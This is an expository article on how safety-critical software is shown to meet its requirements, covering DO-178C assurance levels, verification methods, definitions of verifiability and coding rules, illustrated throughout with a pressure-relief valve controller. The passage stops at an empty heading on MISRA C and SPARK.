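# Verifiability in safety certification: how software is shown to meet its requirements

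## Certification, requirements and the four verification methods

An algorithm, program or other engineering product is verifiable to the extent that someone can show it meets its requirements. They may do this by proving it mathematically, testing the product, demonstrating it in use or examining it closely. Verifiability matters most where failures can kill people. Before an airliner or a railway signalling system enters service, its maker has to convince somebody else with evidence that it is safe, and much of what such products do now depends on software.

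Certification is the last step in that process, when an authority or an independent assessor accepts, on evidence, that a product meets the rules that apply to it. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes it as an audit in which engineers give the evidence from their checks to a certifying authority, which decides whether the design may fly. Each design is certified once, however many copies the manufacturer builds, and each copy then gets a smaller check for workmanship. That second check reveals little about software, because the copies are identical and any design mistake is in all of them.

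An artefact is anything that development produces and someone can examine, such as a requirement, a design, source code, executable code or a trained model. A requirement is a statement of what a product must do or be that someone can check an implementation against.

### A pressure-relief controller

One example is a small program that controls the relief valve on a pressurised vessel. Every 10 ms it reads the pressure p, in bar. After three consecutive readings above 8 bar it trips, and from then on it commands the valve to open to 25(p − 6) percent, clamped to the range 0 to 100. The command is therefore 50 percent at 8 bar, 100 percent at 10 bar, and zero when the pressure falls back to 6 bar. Without the clamp, the formula would give 150 percent at 12 bar and −25 percent at 5 bar, which are not possible valve positions.

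The controller has five requirements:

- R1: the valve command always lies in the range 0 to 100 percent.
- R2: the controller issues the valve command within 50 ms of the pressure passing 8 bar.
- R3: an operator can close the valve from the panel.
- R4: the limit in the code is the approved value.
- R5: the valve "responds quickly".

R5 is a bad requirement, and it is on the list for that reason.

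### From regulation to evidence

Civil aviation has an unusually explicit chain from law to evidence. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the chain starts with a regulation, §25.1309. It requires manufacturers to design an aeroplane's systems so that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and no single failure can cause one. It does not cover how to write or check code.

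The next link is a means of compliance, a method the authority has agreed to accept for showing that a rule is met. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, publishes these in advisory circulars. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers §25.1309 for aircraft systems as a whole and refers readers to a separate circular for software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). In the software circular, the FAA recognises DO-178C, an industry standard published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA. Its European partner, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

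The FAA calls following DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A manufacturer may propose another, but one that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator, EASA, is stricter about alternatives. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the counterpart to the FAA's software circular, a substitute must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA approves it product by product. Manufacturers seem to use alternatives rarely. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, was the primary way to get software approved for commercial aeroplanes for about two decades.

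DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. One objective, for instance, is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements. The objectives are binding, but *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) points out that developers may plan different activities from those in the text, subject to the authority's approval. The evidence consists mostly of documents: plans, test cases and procedures, test results, and trace data that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the controller, the trace data would link R1 to the lines that clamp the command and to the tests designed to push it out of range.

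Certification works differently in other industries. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports that carmakers need type approval for a new vehicle model but not certification for individual equipment, and that they adopt the functional safety standard ISO 26262 voluntarily. On European railways, where EN 50128 covers the software, an independent assessor must examine the system and its safety case before anyone can apply for safety approval. IEC 61508 covers general industrial control, including the pressure controller, and grades safety functions from 1 to 4 by how much they must reduce risk.

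### From system requirements to code

R1 to R5 come from a requirement on the whole system, such as that the vessel must not burst. Engineers allocate part of the job to software, and software developers turn that part into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. For all but the least critical software, they then design an architecture and write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable code that runs on the target computer.

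Something can be lost at each step, so checking only the last one is not enough. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. For the least critical software that has any objectives, the argument rests on two claims: that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. They explain that both are necessary because, if the first is false, a program can meet its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function.

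Refinement also adds requirements. For example, "the vessel must not burst" does not imply the rule about three consecutive readings. A developer added that rule so that one noisy reading would not open the valve. But if the pressure passes 8 bar just after a reading and stays high, the third high reading comes almost 30 ms later, which leaves about 20 ms of R2's 50 ms for computing and sending the command. If the pressure hovers around 8 bar, every low reading restarts the count, and the trip may come late or never. A programmer cannot settle whether the vessel can tolerate that. DO-178C calls requirements that arise this way during software development derived requirements. Developers must pass them back to the people responsible for system safety, who analyse how they could affect the system.

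### Verification and validation

Verification checks that an artefact meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements, and the product built to them, meet users' needs and keep them safe. NASA's question for verification is "Was the end product realized right?" and its question for validation is "Was the right end product realized?"

Suppose the approved limit for the controller is 8 bar, but the vessel can withstand only 7. The code contains the approved value, so it meets R4 and verification succeeds, but the vessel still bursts. Further checking of the code against R4 would not have helped, because the mistake is in the requirement.

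The meaning of "validation" varies a little between fields. NASA validates mainly the finished product, under realistic conditions and with typical users. In aviation, the word usually applies to requirements. FAA guidance recommends validating that the requirements are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the industry's recommended practice one level above software, makes the same distinction.

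DO-178C deals almost entirely with verification. Holloway identifies a fundamental assumption implicit in the standard, that if there is good reason to believe the software is correct, there is good reason to believe it will not contribute to unsafe conditions. Correctness and safety are different in general, so the assumption is reasonable only if a separate safety process has worked, the software's requirements are adequate, and someone has analysed the derived requirements.

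Holloway wrote in 2013 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor readings, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The code did what its requirements specified, but the requirements and the assumptions behind them were faulty, including assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise the problem and react. Congress later instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the 2024 circular carries out that instruction.

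### Assurance levels

An assurance level determines how much evidence the developer must produce, based on how bad a failure could be. Producing evidence takes time and money, so less is required for a cabin reading light than for the flight controls. In aviation, engineers assign the level during the system safety process, before the main software development begins. They list what could go wrong with each function, classify the worst effect, and use that classification to choose a level from A to E.

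| Level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives (of which with independence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 (30) |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 (18) |
| C | Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 (5) |
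| D | Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | 26 (2) |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item is not the person who wrote it. The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, where verification extends to the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but it requires independence for more of them.

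The probability column applies to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, not to the software itself. Engineers can calculate these probabilities for parts that break at known rates. A programming error, however, is present from the first day and appears whenever the triggering inputs arrive, and a DO-178C level carries no failure rate. For simple systems, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection as ways to find such errors. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The FAA therefore relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The required rigour rises with the severity of the possible effects.

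Delseny and colleagues note that engineers also consider the architecture of the system around the software when they assign the level. If the pressure controller were the only protection several workers had against a burst vessel, it would belong at level A on this scale. If the vessel also had an independent spring-loaded valve that opened mechanically at 9 bar, there would be a case for a lower level.

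DO-178C does little to explain why there are 71 objectives, or why these were chosen. In many places, Holloway and Graydon could find no explanation in the standard or its supporting document of why meeting a given group of objectives is sufficient for the conclusion it supports. The case for the levels therefore rests heavily on experience, which has been good. But Holloway observes that without knowing the reasons for past success, it is hard to predict whether it will continue.

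### Inspection, analysis, demonstration and test

A verification method is one of the recognised ways to verify. NASA's handbook has four.

Inspection is the visual examination of the finished product, or of drawings, documents and other records. NASA's example is a safety arming pin that must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight" in black letters. An inspector checks this by looking at the flag. To verify R4, someone similarly opens the source code, finds the limit and compares it with the approved value.

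In a demonstration, someone uses the product to show that it meets a requirement, without gathering detailed data. To show that a pilot can reach all the controls, engineers can have a pilot perform flight-related tasks in a cockpit mock-up. NASA also counts one-off feats by experts as demonstrations, such as a test pilot taking an aircraft to the extreme limits of its performance. For R3, an operator presses the button on the panel and observers watch the valve close.

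A test also uses the product, but under controlled conditions and to obtain detailed data. The data distinguish it from a demonstration, so adding a timer to the operator's button would turn that demonstration into a test. To check R2, engineers would raise the pressure past 8 bar on a rig and measure the delay until the command appears. NASA calls testing the most resource-intensive of the methods and notes that it produces data at discrete points. Fifty runs on the rig would give fifty delays, and engineers would have to infer what happens under other conditions.

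Analysis uses mathematical models and calculation to predict whether a design will do what it should. It includes simulation and arguments from similarity to an older product that has already passed. NASA's engineers generally use it when there is no hardware to test yet. It has a wider use with software, because the program text is already precise enough to reason about. For R1, an engineer can argue from the clamp alone that no pressure produces a command outside 0 to 100, provided the code implements the clamp correctly.

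Other bodies classify verification methods differently. European space standards list test, analysis, inspection and "review of design", which means checking design documents and drawings. They count demonstration, which NASA lists separately, as a form of test. DO-178C uses reviews, analyses and tests. In DO-178C, a review is a qualitative judgement by a person, often with a checklist, while an analysis must give repeatable evidence. What NASA calls "inspection" of source code is therefore usually called a "review" in an aviation project, so an engineer who moves between the two fields has to ask what a colleague means by either word.

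None of these methods can verify R5. An inspector has no criterion to compare against, and a test engineer with a perfect record of the valve's movements still cannot tell whether 200 ms is quick. DO-178C has objectives for the verifiability of requirements, and R5 would fail them before anyone wrote any code.

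## What it means for an artefact to be verifiable

Engineers apply the word "verifiable" to requirements, code and documents, and the published definitions differ slightly. The differences don't matter for most of the controller's requirements. For example, R4 is verifiable and R5 is not under any sensible definition. The differences matter when the code is wrong, when a check costs too much, or when the developer can carry out a check but the assessor cannot.

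### Published definitions

Two of the definitions come from a white paper on machine learning by Delseny and colleagues, but both also fit ordinary software. The first defines verifiability as the ability to evaluate an implementation of requirements "to determine that they have been met". Delseny and colleagues adapted it from ARP4754A, the previous edition of the aviation industry's system guidelines. The second defines verifiability as the ability of an artefact, such as an algorithm or a piece of code, to be "shown compliant with the requirements that it implements".

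Under the DO-178C standard, an item of information is verifiable when "a person or tool" can check whether it is correct (Holloway, 2015, *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*). This covers everything a developer produces as evidence, including plans, requirements, code and test results. A test report, for example, can be verifiable because a second engineer can rerun the tests and compare the results. Each item should also be unambiguous, complete, consistent, modifiable and traceable.

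IEEE 830, a guide to writing software requirements, has a stricter definition. Under this definition, as summarised in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008), requirements are verifiable if a finite and cost-effective process exists to show that the software implements each of them. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, last revised the guide in 1998 (IEEE, 1998) and replaced it in 2011, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Software Requirement Specifications for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013) endorsed the 1998 edition, with exceptions, for nuclear power plants.

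Other definitions list the methods a verifier may use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe. They call a requirement verifiable if someone can establish that it has been implemented, using typical methods such as inspection, static analysis (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing, or methods still being developed, such as simulation. POSOMAS's *Checklist*, a list of questions for reviewing requirements, gives a similar list and adds that a clear pass/fail criterion must be possible. It also includes the cost of satisfying a requirement, under feasibility, but that cost can be low even when the requirement is very expensive to check.

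### Faulty code

Suppose the programmer mistakenly typed 80 instead of 8 for the controller's limit. According to R4, the limit in the code is the approved value, but anyone who opens the source file can see within a minute that the two differ.

Read literally, the "shown compliant" definition makes this program unverifiable against R4, because nobody can show that it complies when it doesn't. If the programmer then deletes the stray zero, the program becomes verifiable, even though checking it is exactly as easy as before. The IEEE definition has the same problem, since no process can show that software implements a requirement when it does not. Under the "evaluate" definition, the program was verifiable all along and failed the evaluation. That is surely the better answer, because people whose job is finding mistakes have little use for a property that a program loses whenever it contains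 one.

An artefact is verifiable if there is a check that passes it if it meets the requirement and fails it if it does not. It is not enough that someone could show that the code complies, supposing that it does, because an inspector who signs every listing without opening it would satisfy that condition. That inspector would also sign the program with 80 in it, which the check has to fail. "Can be shown to meet its requirements" is a safe shorthand for this definition.

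The word "shown" is stronger than "evaluated", read loosely, because some checks can refute a requirement but cannot establish that it is met. A single run in which the valve command reaches 110 percent refutes R1, while a thousand runs in which it stays in range leave the untried pressures open. An engineer who had only those runs could evaluate the controller for years without being entitled to say that it meets R1, which is the assurance a certifying authority wants.

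### Requirements that nobody can check

The problem with R5 is its wording, because no change to the code would make "responds quickly" checkable. If someone rewrites it as "the valve reaches the commanded position within 200 ms", the same controller and valve become verifiable against it. Verifiability therefore depends on the requirement as well as the code.

Meyer (2011), in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, approvingly quotes similar examples from IEEE 830: "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen". Delseny and colleagues go further and make verifiability part of the definition of a requirement, as something "against which an implementation can be verified". By that definition, R5 is not a requirement. That seems too strict, because people often write requirements like R5 and reviewers need a way to say what is wrong with them.

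Meyer objects to another example in the guide, which classes "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as nonverifiable because testing it is theoretically impossible. One interpretation Meyer considers is that no finite set of tests can guarantee the property. That is true, but it is equally true of a program that only has to read an integer and print it, since nobody can try all the integers. It is also true of the guide's own example of a verifiable requirement, that output appear within 20 seconds 60 percent of the time and within 30 seconds always. The 60 percent condition is even harder to test, because the tester must first make assumptions about probabilities.

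The guide may instead be referring to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. But people can still settle the question for particular programs. Meyer gives the example of a loop that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, adding one each time round, which obviously ends. Harder loops may need a proof, typically one that finds a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink for ever.

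In *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification*, Davis, Overmyer and colleagues seem to make the same mistake about the opposite requirement. They class "the system shall never halt" as unverifiable because it is equivalent to the halting problem. The pressure controller is a counterexample. Its main loop has no exit, so it runs for ever unless it crashes or loses power, and a reader can see this. Inside the loop it reads a pressure, does some arithmetic and sends a command, with no inner loop to get stuck in, so each cycle ends. Meyer makes a similar point about operating systems, which may run indefinitely but are made of steps that have to finish. Both requirements can be verified by reasoning but not by testing, and the guide went wrong by treating testing as the only method of verification.

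### Checks that are too expensive or closed to the assessor

Davis and colleagues also describe requirements that are not worth checking because doing so would take too much money or too many lives. Their example is a system that must, in a reactor meltdown, reduce deaths within 20 miles by at least 80 percent. The requirement sets a numerical target and a test is conceivable, but the test would require deliberately causing a meltdown.

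Suppose the controller's pressure sensor can give 4,096 different readings, and an engineer wants to try every possible run of three readings to confirm that the controller trips only when all three are above 8 bar. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion runs on the rig, at 10 ms a reading, would take about 65 years. A desktop simulation that got through a million runs a second would finish in about 19 hours. Both checks are finite, so verification is possible in principle either way, but only the simulation meets the IEEE test of cost-effectiveness. The simulation doesn't show whether the controller behaves the same way on the real hardware.

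None of these definitions specifies who must be able to check the artefact. Suppose a supplier wrote the controller and delivers only the executable code. Its engineers can confirm R4 at once by reading the limit in the source. An assessor with only the executable can raise the pressure and see roughly where the controller trips, which is weaker evidence for the same claim. The supplier's engineers would satisfy DO-178C's phrase "a person or tool", but that is not enough for certification, which is meant to convince someone other than the maker.

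Verifiers differ in expertise as well as access. Bloomfield and colleagues note that people who are not experts in machine learning can struggle to turn its statistical confidence measures into criteria for acceptable risk. An assessor may therefore have all the files and still be unable to judge whether the software meets the requirement.

### A relation with five terms

These cases suggest that verifiability is a relation between an artefact, a requirement, a method, a budget and a verifier. The artefact is verifiable if the verifier can use the method, within the budget, to determine reliably enough for the purpose whether the artefact meets the requirement.

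Engineers consider much the same things when they plan verification. In *System Verification*, Snoderly and Faisandier describe a unit they call a verification action. The planner identifies the element to check and the reference that defines the expected result. Someone then obtains a result, compares it with the expected one and deduces how correct the element is. The planner also chooses a technique within constraints such as cost, time, technical feasibility and the availability of equipment and qualified people.

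Each published definition specifies some of these elements and leaves the rest to the reader. Delseny and colleagues name the artefact and the requirement. DO-178C adds a verifier, though almost any will do. IEEE 830 adds a budget, and Bloomfield and colleagues add methods. The definitions agree on easy examples because it hardly matters there which elements are left out. Anyone can check R4, for instance, in a minute with a source file.

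A programmer can make code easier or harder to verify without changing what it does. One version of the controller might store its limit as 8.0 under the name "trip pressure in bar". Another might compare raw sensor counts with the number 2048, which is also 8 bar on a sensor that divides 16 bar into 4,096 steps. To check R4 in the second version, an inspector needs the sensor's data sheet and has to convert the number to bar. If the number appears in six places, the inspector has to find all six.

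People rarely spell out all five terms. Someone who calls a program verifiable without qualification presumably means that, for each of its requirements, some competent person has a suitable method at a price the project can afford. Certification defines the terms more strictly. The verifier must be the assessor or someone whose work the assessor can examine, the authority must accept the method, and the assurance level determines how much evidence is enough.

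### Whether verifiability comes in degrees

Once all five terms are fixed, along with how reliable the answer must be, an artefact is either verifiable or not. But engineers also call one design more verifiable than another, and they could be using any of several scales to compare them.

One measure of verifiability is the number of requirements that a verifier can settle. Delseny and colleagues measure provability this way, assigning a higher degree when mathematics can guarantee a larger set of properties. By this measure, the controller is verifiable against four of its five requirements, or 80 percent. If an engineer splits R1 into two requirements, one for the lower limit of 0 and one for the upper limit of 100, the count rises to five out of six, or 83 percent, even though the controller hasn't changed.

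Davis and colleagues use cost. For a specification with n requirements, where C is the total cost of verifying them and T the total time, they propose

verifiability = n / (n + C + T)

The formula gives 1 when checking is free and instantaneous and approaches 0 as the cost or time increases. Because it adds money to time, the score depends on the units. Suppose verifying R1 to R4 costs 8,000 dollars and takes four weeks. In thousands of dollars and weeks, the score is 4 / (4 + 8 + 4), or 0.25. In dollars and days, it is 4 / (4 + 8,000 + 28), or about 0.0005. The formula could still rank two specifications if everyone used the same units, but the choice of units would determine how many days are worth a dollar. Davis and colleagues themselves say that verifiability is difficult to measure, and they see no useful number for ambiguous or undecidable requirements.

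Finally, artefacts differ in how conclusively they can be verified. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, for machine learning, even a simple, precise and unambiguous requirement may be impossible to demonstrate with a 100 percent guarantee. They recommend defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall. The threshold gives a certifying authority the yes-or-no answer it needs, but somebody still has to defend where it is set.

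These scales can rank two designs differently. One design may allow quick but weak checks of twenty requirements, while another allows proofs of only three, each taking much more work. There is no agreed way to weigh one scale against another, so a comparison is safe only when one design is at least as good in every respect. The controller with the named limit meets this condition when compared with the one that uses 2048, because an inspector can make every check on it that they can make on the other, with the same confidence and no more work. In other cases, a writer who calls one design "more verifiable" needs to say in what way.

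### Neighbouring properties

Delseny and colleagues asked what properties a system based on machine learning should have for certification. Their working group, with members from aviation, rail and the car industry, chose eight "high-level properties" that it considered necessary but not sufficient: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Several of the others are easy to confuse with verifiability, as are the words "verified", "correct" and "safe".

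An artefact is verifiable if someone could check it, and verified once it has passed its checks. Plenty of software is verifiable but has not been verified. Snoderly and Faisandier's list of common pitfalls includes skipping verification to save time and stopping it when the money runs out.

Verifiability is also distinct from correctness. The controller with the limit of 80 is verifiable but incorrect, and the supplier's executable may be correct even though the assessor cannot establish that it is. A successful check also does not make a product safe, as the example of the vessel that could withstand only 7 bar showed.

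The FAA has tried to reduce certification to a small set of properties. Delseny and colleagues report that its "overarching properties" initiative had settled on three by 2019. Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the implementation is correct with respect to those functions under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation which the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. Verifiability bears most directly on correctness. Innocuity needs separate attention because tests of the requirements can miss the effects of such extra parts. For example, if the controller still contained a diagnostic routine from its development that held the valve shut whenever a technician plugged in a laptop, tests of R1 to R4 without a laptop would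 all pass.

Auditability is the extent to which an independent examiner can review the development and verification process, whereas verifiability concerns the product. A hobbyist's controller with clear code and no records could be verifiable against R1 but nearly impossible to audit. A company could also keep immaculate records of its attempts to verify R5, which would make those attempts auditable even if they failed. Auditability complements verifiability when an assessor cannot repeat every check and must rely on evidence that the developer's checks were sound.

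Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a machine-learning model behaves. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that conventional software does not need it as a separate property, because requirements and trace data already account for each line of code. They also point out that a designer, an authority, a pilot and an accident investigator may each need a different explanation. A pilot, for example, may want to know the reason for advice before acting on it. Such an explanation may help someone decide what to check, but it covers particular behaviour and does not establish that a requirement always holds. Conversely, a proof can establish that a huge formula never exceeds 100 without making the formula easier to understand.

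Verifiability depends on specifiability, the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. Vidot and colleagues give the example of software that recognises runways. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all light and weather and through every imperfect camera, so developers use millions of images and hope that these fill the gaps. Where a requirement is missing, a verifier has nothing to check the software against. But a developer who cannot specify what a runway looks like can still require an answer within 100 ms, and the software may be verifiable against that requirement.

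### From four methods to four properties

In their chapter on verifiability, Delseny and colleagues focus on two properties, provability and testability. Provability is the extent to which mathematics can guarantee a set of properties of an algorithm, and testability is the extent to which someone can verify those properties by running the algorithm in specific scenarios. In a footnote, they add that one could also consider "demonstrability" and "inspectability", based on "the usual verification means". Each of the four properties therefore comes from a verification method and describes how well that method can verify a given artefact.

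The footnote leaves the last two undefined, but demonstration and inspection, the methods behind them, supply what is missing.

| Property | What it depends on | Related method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability | How many required properties mathematics can guarantee | Analysis, in part | R1, from the clamp |
| Testability | How many required properties runs in chosen scenarios can verify | Test | R2, with a timer on the rig |
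| Demonstrability | How far operating the product, without detailed measurement, can show compliance | Demonstration | R3, with an operator at the panel |
| Inspectability | How far a reader can judge compliance without running anything | Inspection | R4, from the source code |

Three of the rows match well, but the first does not, because analysis is much broader than proof. Snoderly and Faisandier count logical reasoning as analysis, which covers proof, but they also count probabilistic calculation, modelling and simulation. NASA adds similarity to an earlier product. An engineer who estimates from a model that the valve will probably open in time has done an analysis but has not guaranteed that it will.

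Delseny and colleagues explain that provability covers any verification method with a mathematical basis, not only deductive proof, in which someone derives a conclusion step by step from axioms. It also includes model checking, which explores all the states a system can reach, and abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole ranges of values at once. These methods all produce strong results, whereas "analysis" names an activity whose results may be strong or weak.

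Some of the remaining cases fit under testability. Delseny and colleagues discuss simulators as tools for testing, and Snoderly and Faisandier allow test conditions to be real or simulated. Running the controller's actual code against a simulated vessel can therefore reasonably be called a test. If an engineer also replaces the controller with a simplified model, the result is an analysis, and its accuracy is limited by how closely the model matches the code.

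Similarity fits none of the four properties. Snoderly and Faisandier list it as a separate technique with strict conditions. The new product must be similar to the old one in design, manufacture and use, the old one must have passed checks at least as stringent, and the new one's intended environment must be no harsher. If the controller had already passed every check on one vessel, and the manufacturer wanted to fit it to a second vessel of the same type in the same plant, the earlier results could support R2 for the new installation without anyone proving, testing, demonstrating or inspecting R2 again. The argument would rely on evidence from the first installation, and it would fail if the second vessel's pressure sensor were slower than the first's.

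## Where standards require requirements, designs and code to be verifiable

Under DO-178C, an aviation project must check that its software can be verified, as well as verifying it. A reviewer reads the requirements, and for more critical software the design and source code too, and judges whether they can be verified. The project files this judgement with its test results as evidence for the certifying authority.

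### Four objectives in DO-178C

DO-178C has no verifiability objective at level D. At level C, developers have to show that the high-level requirements are verifiable. Holloway and Graydon count three more verifiability objectives at level B. These cover low-level requirements, software architecture and source code, according to *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells tools for the Ada programming language. Level A has the same four objectives.

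Level B has seven objectives that level C lacks. Three concern verifiability, three concern compatibility with the target computer, and one requires the tests to exercise both outcomes of every decision in the code.

If the pressure controller were level D software, reviewers might still reject R5 ("responds quickly"), because even at that level the high-level requirements have to be unambiguous. If they missed it, the testers would find the problem when they tried to show that the executable code complies with those requirements. Low-level requirements can cause the same problem at level C, where developers must check the executable code against them but nobody has had to show that they are verifiable. The main benefit of the extra objectives at level B is therefore probably that someone finds an uncheckable requirement before programmers have built anything on it.

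At level B, someone other than the author has to check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. But none of the verifiability objectives is on Holloway and Graydon's list of those that need such independence, so programmers may judge the verifiability of their own code. Because they know the code well, they may overestimate how easily others could check it. The independent compliance check gives some protection, because that reviewer will soon notice code that is impossible to follow.

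### How source code fails

Source code fails its verifiability objective if it contains statements or structures that nobody can verify, or if testers have to alter it before they can test it.

Suppose the controller's programmer guards against electrical noise with a loop that rereads the sensor until two successive readings agree. When there is little noise, the loop ends after two readings and every test of R2 passes, but with more noise it might run for a second or a minute. Nobody can show from this code that the controller will always meet R2's 50 ms limit. DO-178C gives a similar example for architecture, an algorithm that calls itself with no limit on how many times.

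Testers sometimes have to alter code that a programmer added for safety. Suppose a second check after the clamp sounds an alarm if the command is still outside 0 to 100. If the clamp works, no pressure reading can set off the alarm. But from level C upwards, the tests have to execute every statement, or someone has to justify the gap. A tester can reach the alarm only by disabling the clamp, and would then be testing a different program from the one the plant will run.

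Ada's built-in checks cause the same difficulty. If a program tries to store a value outside its permitted range, the language raises an exception, and execution follows a separate path. *Guidance for the use of the Ada Programming Language* (1998), a draft from an ISO working group, warns that testers often cannot reach all these paths from outside without modifying the code. It adds that coverage testing becomes much simpler if someone proves that the exceptions can never occur. A proof that the clamp works would similarly justify removing the controller's alarm or leaving it untested.

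Testers may also need to see internal values, such as the controller's count of consecutive high readings. The guidance suggests copying such a value to a variable that exists only for monitoring and that the program never reads. If that variable stays in the delivered code, the plant runs the same program that was tested. The guidance also suggests replacing a monitoring routine with an empty one before delivery. The delivered program then differs from the tested one, and an assessor might reasonably ask for evidence that the swap changes nothing else.

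### What DO-178C leaves unstated

Holloway and Graydon wrote out DO-178C's implicit reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Every branch ends in a data item, such as a plan, a set of test results or the trace data. DO-178C expects each data item to be verifiable and to have five other characteristics, and the whole argument depends on the items having them. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that they do, because no objective requires anyone to show that every data item has all six.

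Requirements get the most attention, but no objective directly requires developers to show that they are complete or modifiable. The standard's glossary suggests that configuration management, the control of versions and changes, includes verifying that items are correct and complete, but the objectives for configuration management do not require it. Other data items may get even less scrutiny. A problem report that reads "timing fault fixed", without naming the file or the test, gives a later reader nothing to check, and the four verifiability objectives do not cover problem reports. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some assessors demand more proof of these characteristics than others do, which may partly explain why the effort of gaining approval seems to vary so much.

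DO-178C gives no reason for many of its objectives, including the verifiability of high-level requirements at level C. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed much less about why, and even less about which levels each should apply to. So there is no official explanation of why source code must be verifiable at level B but not at level C. Holloway points out that without the reasons, it is hard to know what a project could change or drop without making the result worse.

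DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to get the requirements right, so Holloway and Graydon consider it a poor choice when used alone in industries where software developers write their own requirements. They also question whether safety assessment and software development can stay separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more interconnected with the rest of the aircraft.

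### Writing code that people can check

Programmers can make code verifiable by restricting how they use the programming language. The 1998 Ada guidance recommends choosing the verification methods before the restrictions, because each method needs different restrictions. It says that developers who left verification until the code was finished rarely found it cost-effective. They had not designed the code to be verified, the analyses were expensive and revealed little, and any errors were found when they cost the most to fix.

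In *The Power of 10*, Holzmann proposed ten rules for safety-critical code, drawing on work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The table below includes several of them alongside restrictions from the Ada guidance.

| Restriction | Check that it makes possible |
|---|---|
| No recursion | Calculating the most stack memory the program can use |
| A fixed upper limit on every loop | Calculating the longest time a task can take |
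| No new memory after start-up | Adding up total memory use in advance |
| No jumps to arbitrary points in the code | Tracing the order in which statements can run |
| No two names for the same piece of data | Tracing which inputs affect each output, and proof |
| Short functions | Reading and testing each function as a unit |

Recursion occurs when a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each active function keeps its data on the stack, an area of memory that can overflow. Suppose the controller's main function uses 64 bytes and calls two others, one that reads the sensor and uses 32 bytes, and one that calculates the command and uses 48. The calculation function calls the clamp, which uses 16. The deepest chain is main, calculation and clamp, so the program never needs more than 64 + 48 + 16 = 128 bytes for these functions. Without recursion, every chain of calls ends,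 and a tool can list them all. If the clamp could call the calculation function again, there might be no deepest chain.

The ban helps meet the DO-178C objective that source code be verifiable. AdaCore lists the stack calculation under a different objective, that source code be accurate and consistent.

Holzmann's rule for loops, as reproduced by Perforce, a maker of code-checking tools, requires programmers to make it "trivially possible" for a tool to prove a limit on the number of iterations. A loop whose limit the tool cannot prove breaks the rule even if it always ends. The controller's loop for noisy readings would break the rule. If the programmer limits that loop to five attempts of 1 ms each, it takes at most 5 ms of the roughly 20 ms that R2 leaves after the third high reading.

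The limit raises the question of what the controller should do if the fifth attempt also fails. The original loop hid this question because it retried indefinitely. Holzmann recommends that the function report an error, but someone still has to decide whether the valve should then open, close or stay where it is. That decision is a derived requirement, and the people responsible for system safety have to see it.

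The controller's main loop has to run forever, so Holzmann reverses the rule for such loops. A tool should be able to prove that they cannot end.

Programs that request memory as they run may wait an unpredictable time for it, or run out after several weeks. If the controller allocates all its memory at start-up, an engineer can compare the total with what the hardware has. According to the Ada guidance, this also removes the need to show that the stack will never collide with the heap, the area from which programs take memory on request.

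Limits on complexity mainly help people. Holzmann's rules limit a function to about 60 lines, roughly what fits on a printed page. Shorter functions can also reduce the number of tests needed. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through the code. If the programmer splits them into two functions of five decisions each, and neither function affects the other, each has 32 routes, for a total of 64. But if the functions share data, the split makes the code look simpler without removing any combinations.

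Perforce's checking tool enforces seven of the ten rules. A project that adopts all ten needs another tool or a human reviewer for the other three.

### MISRA C and SPARK

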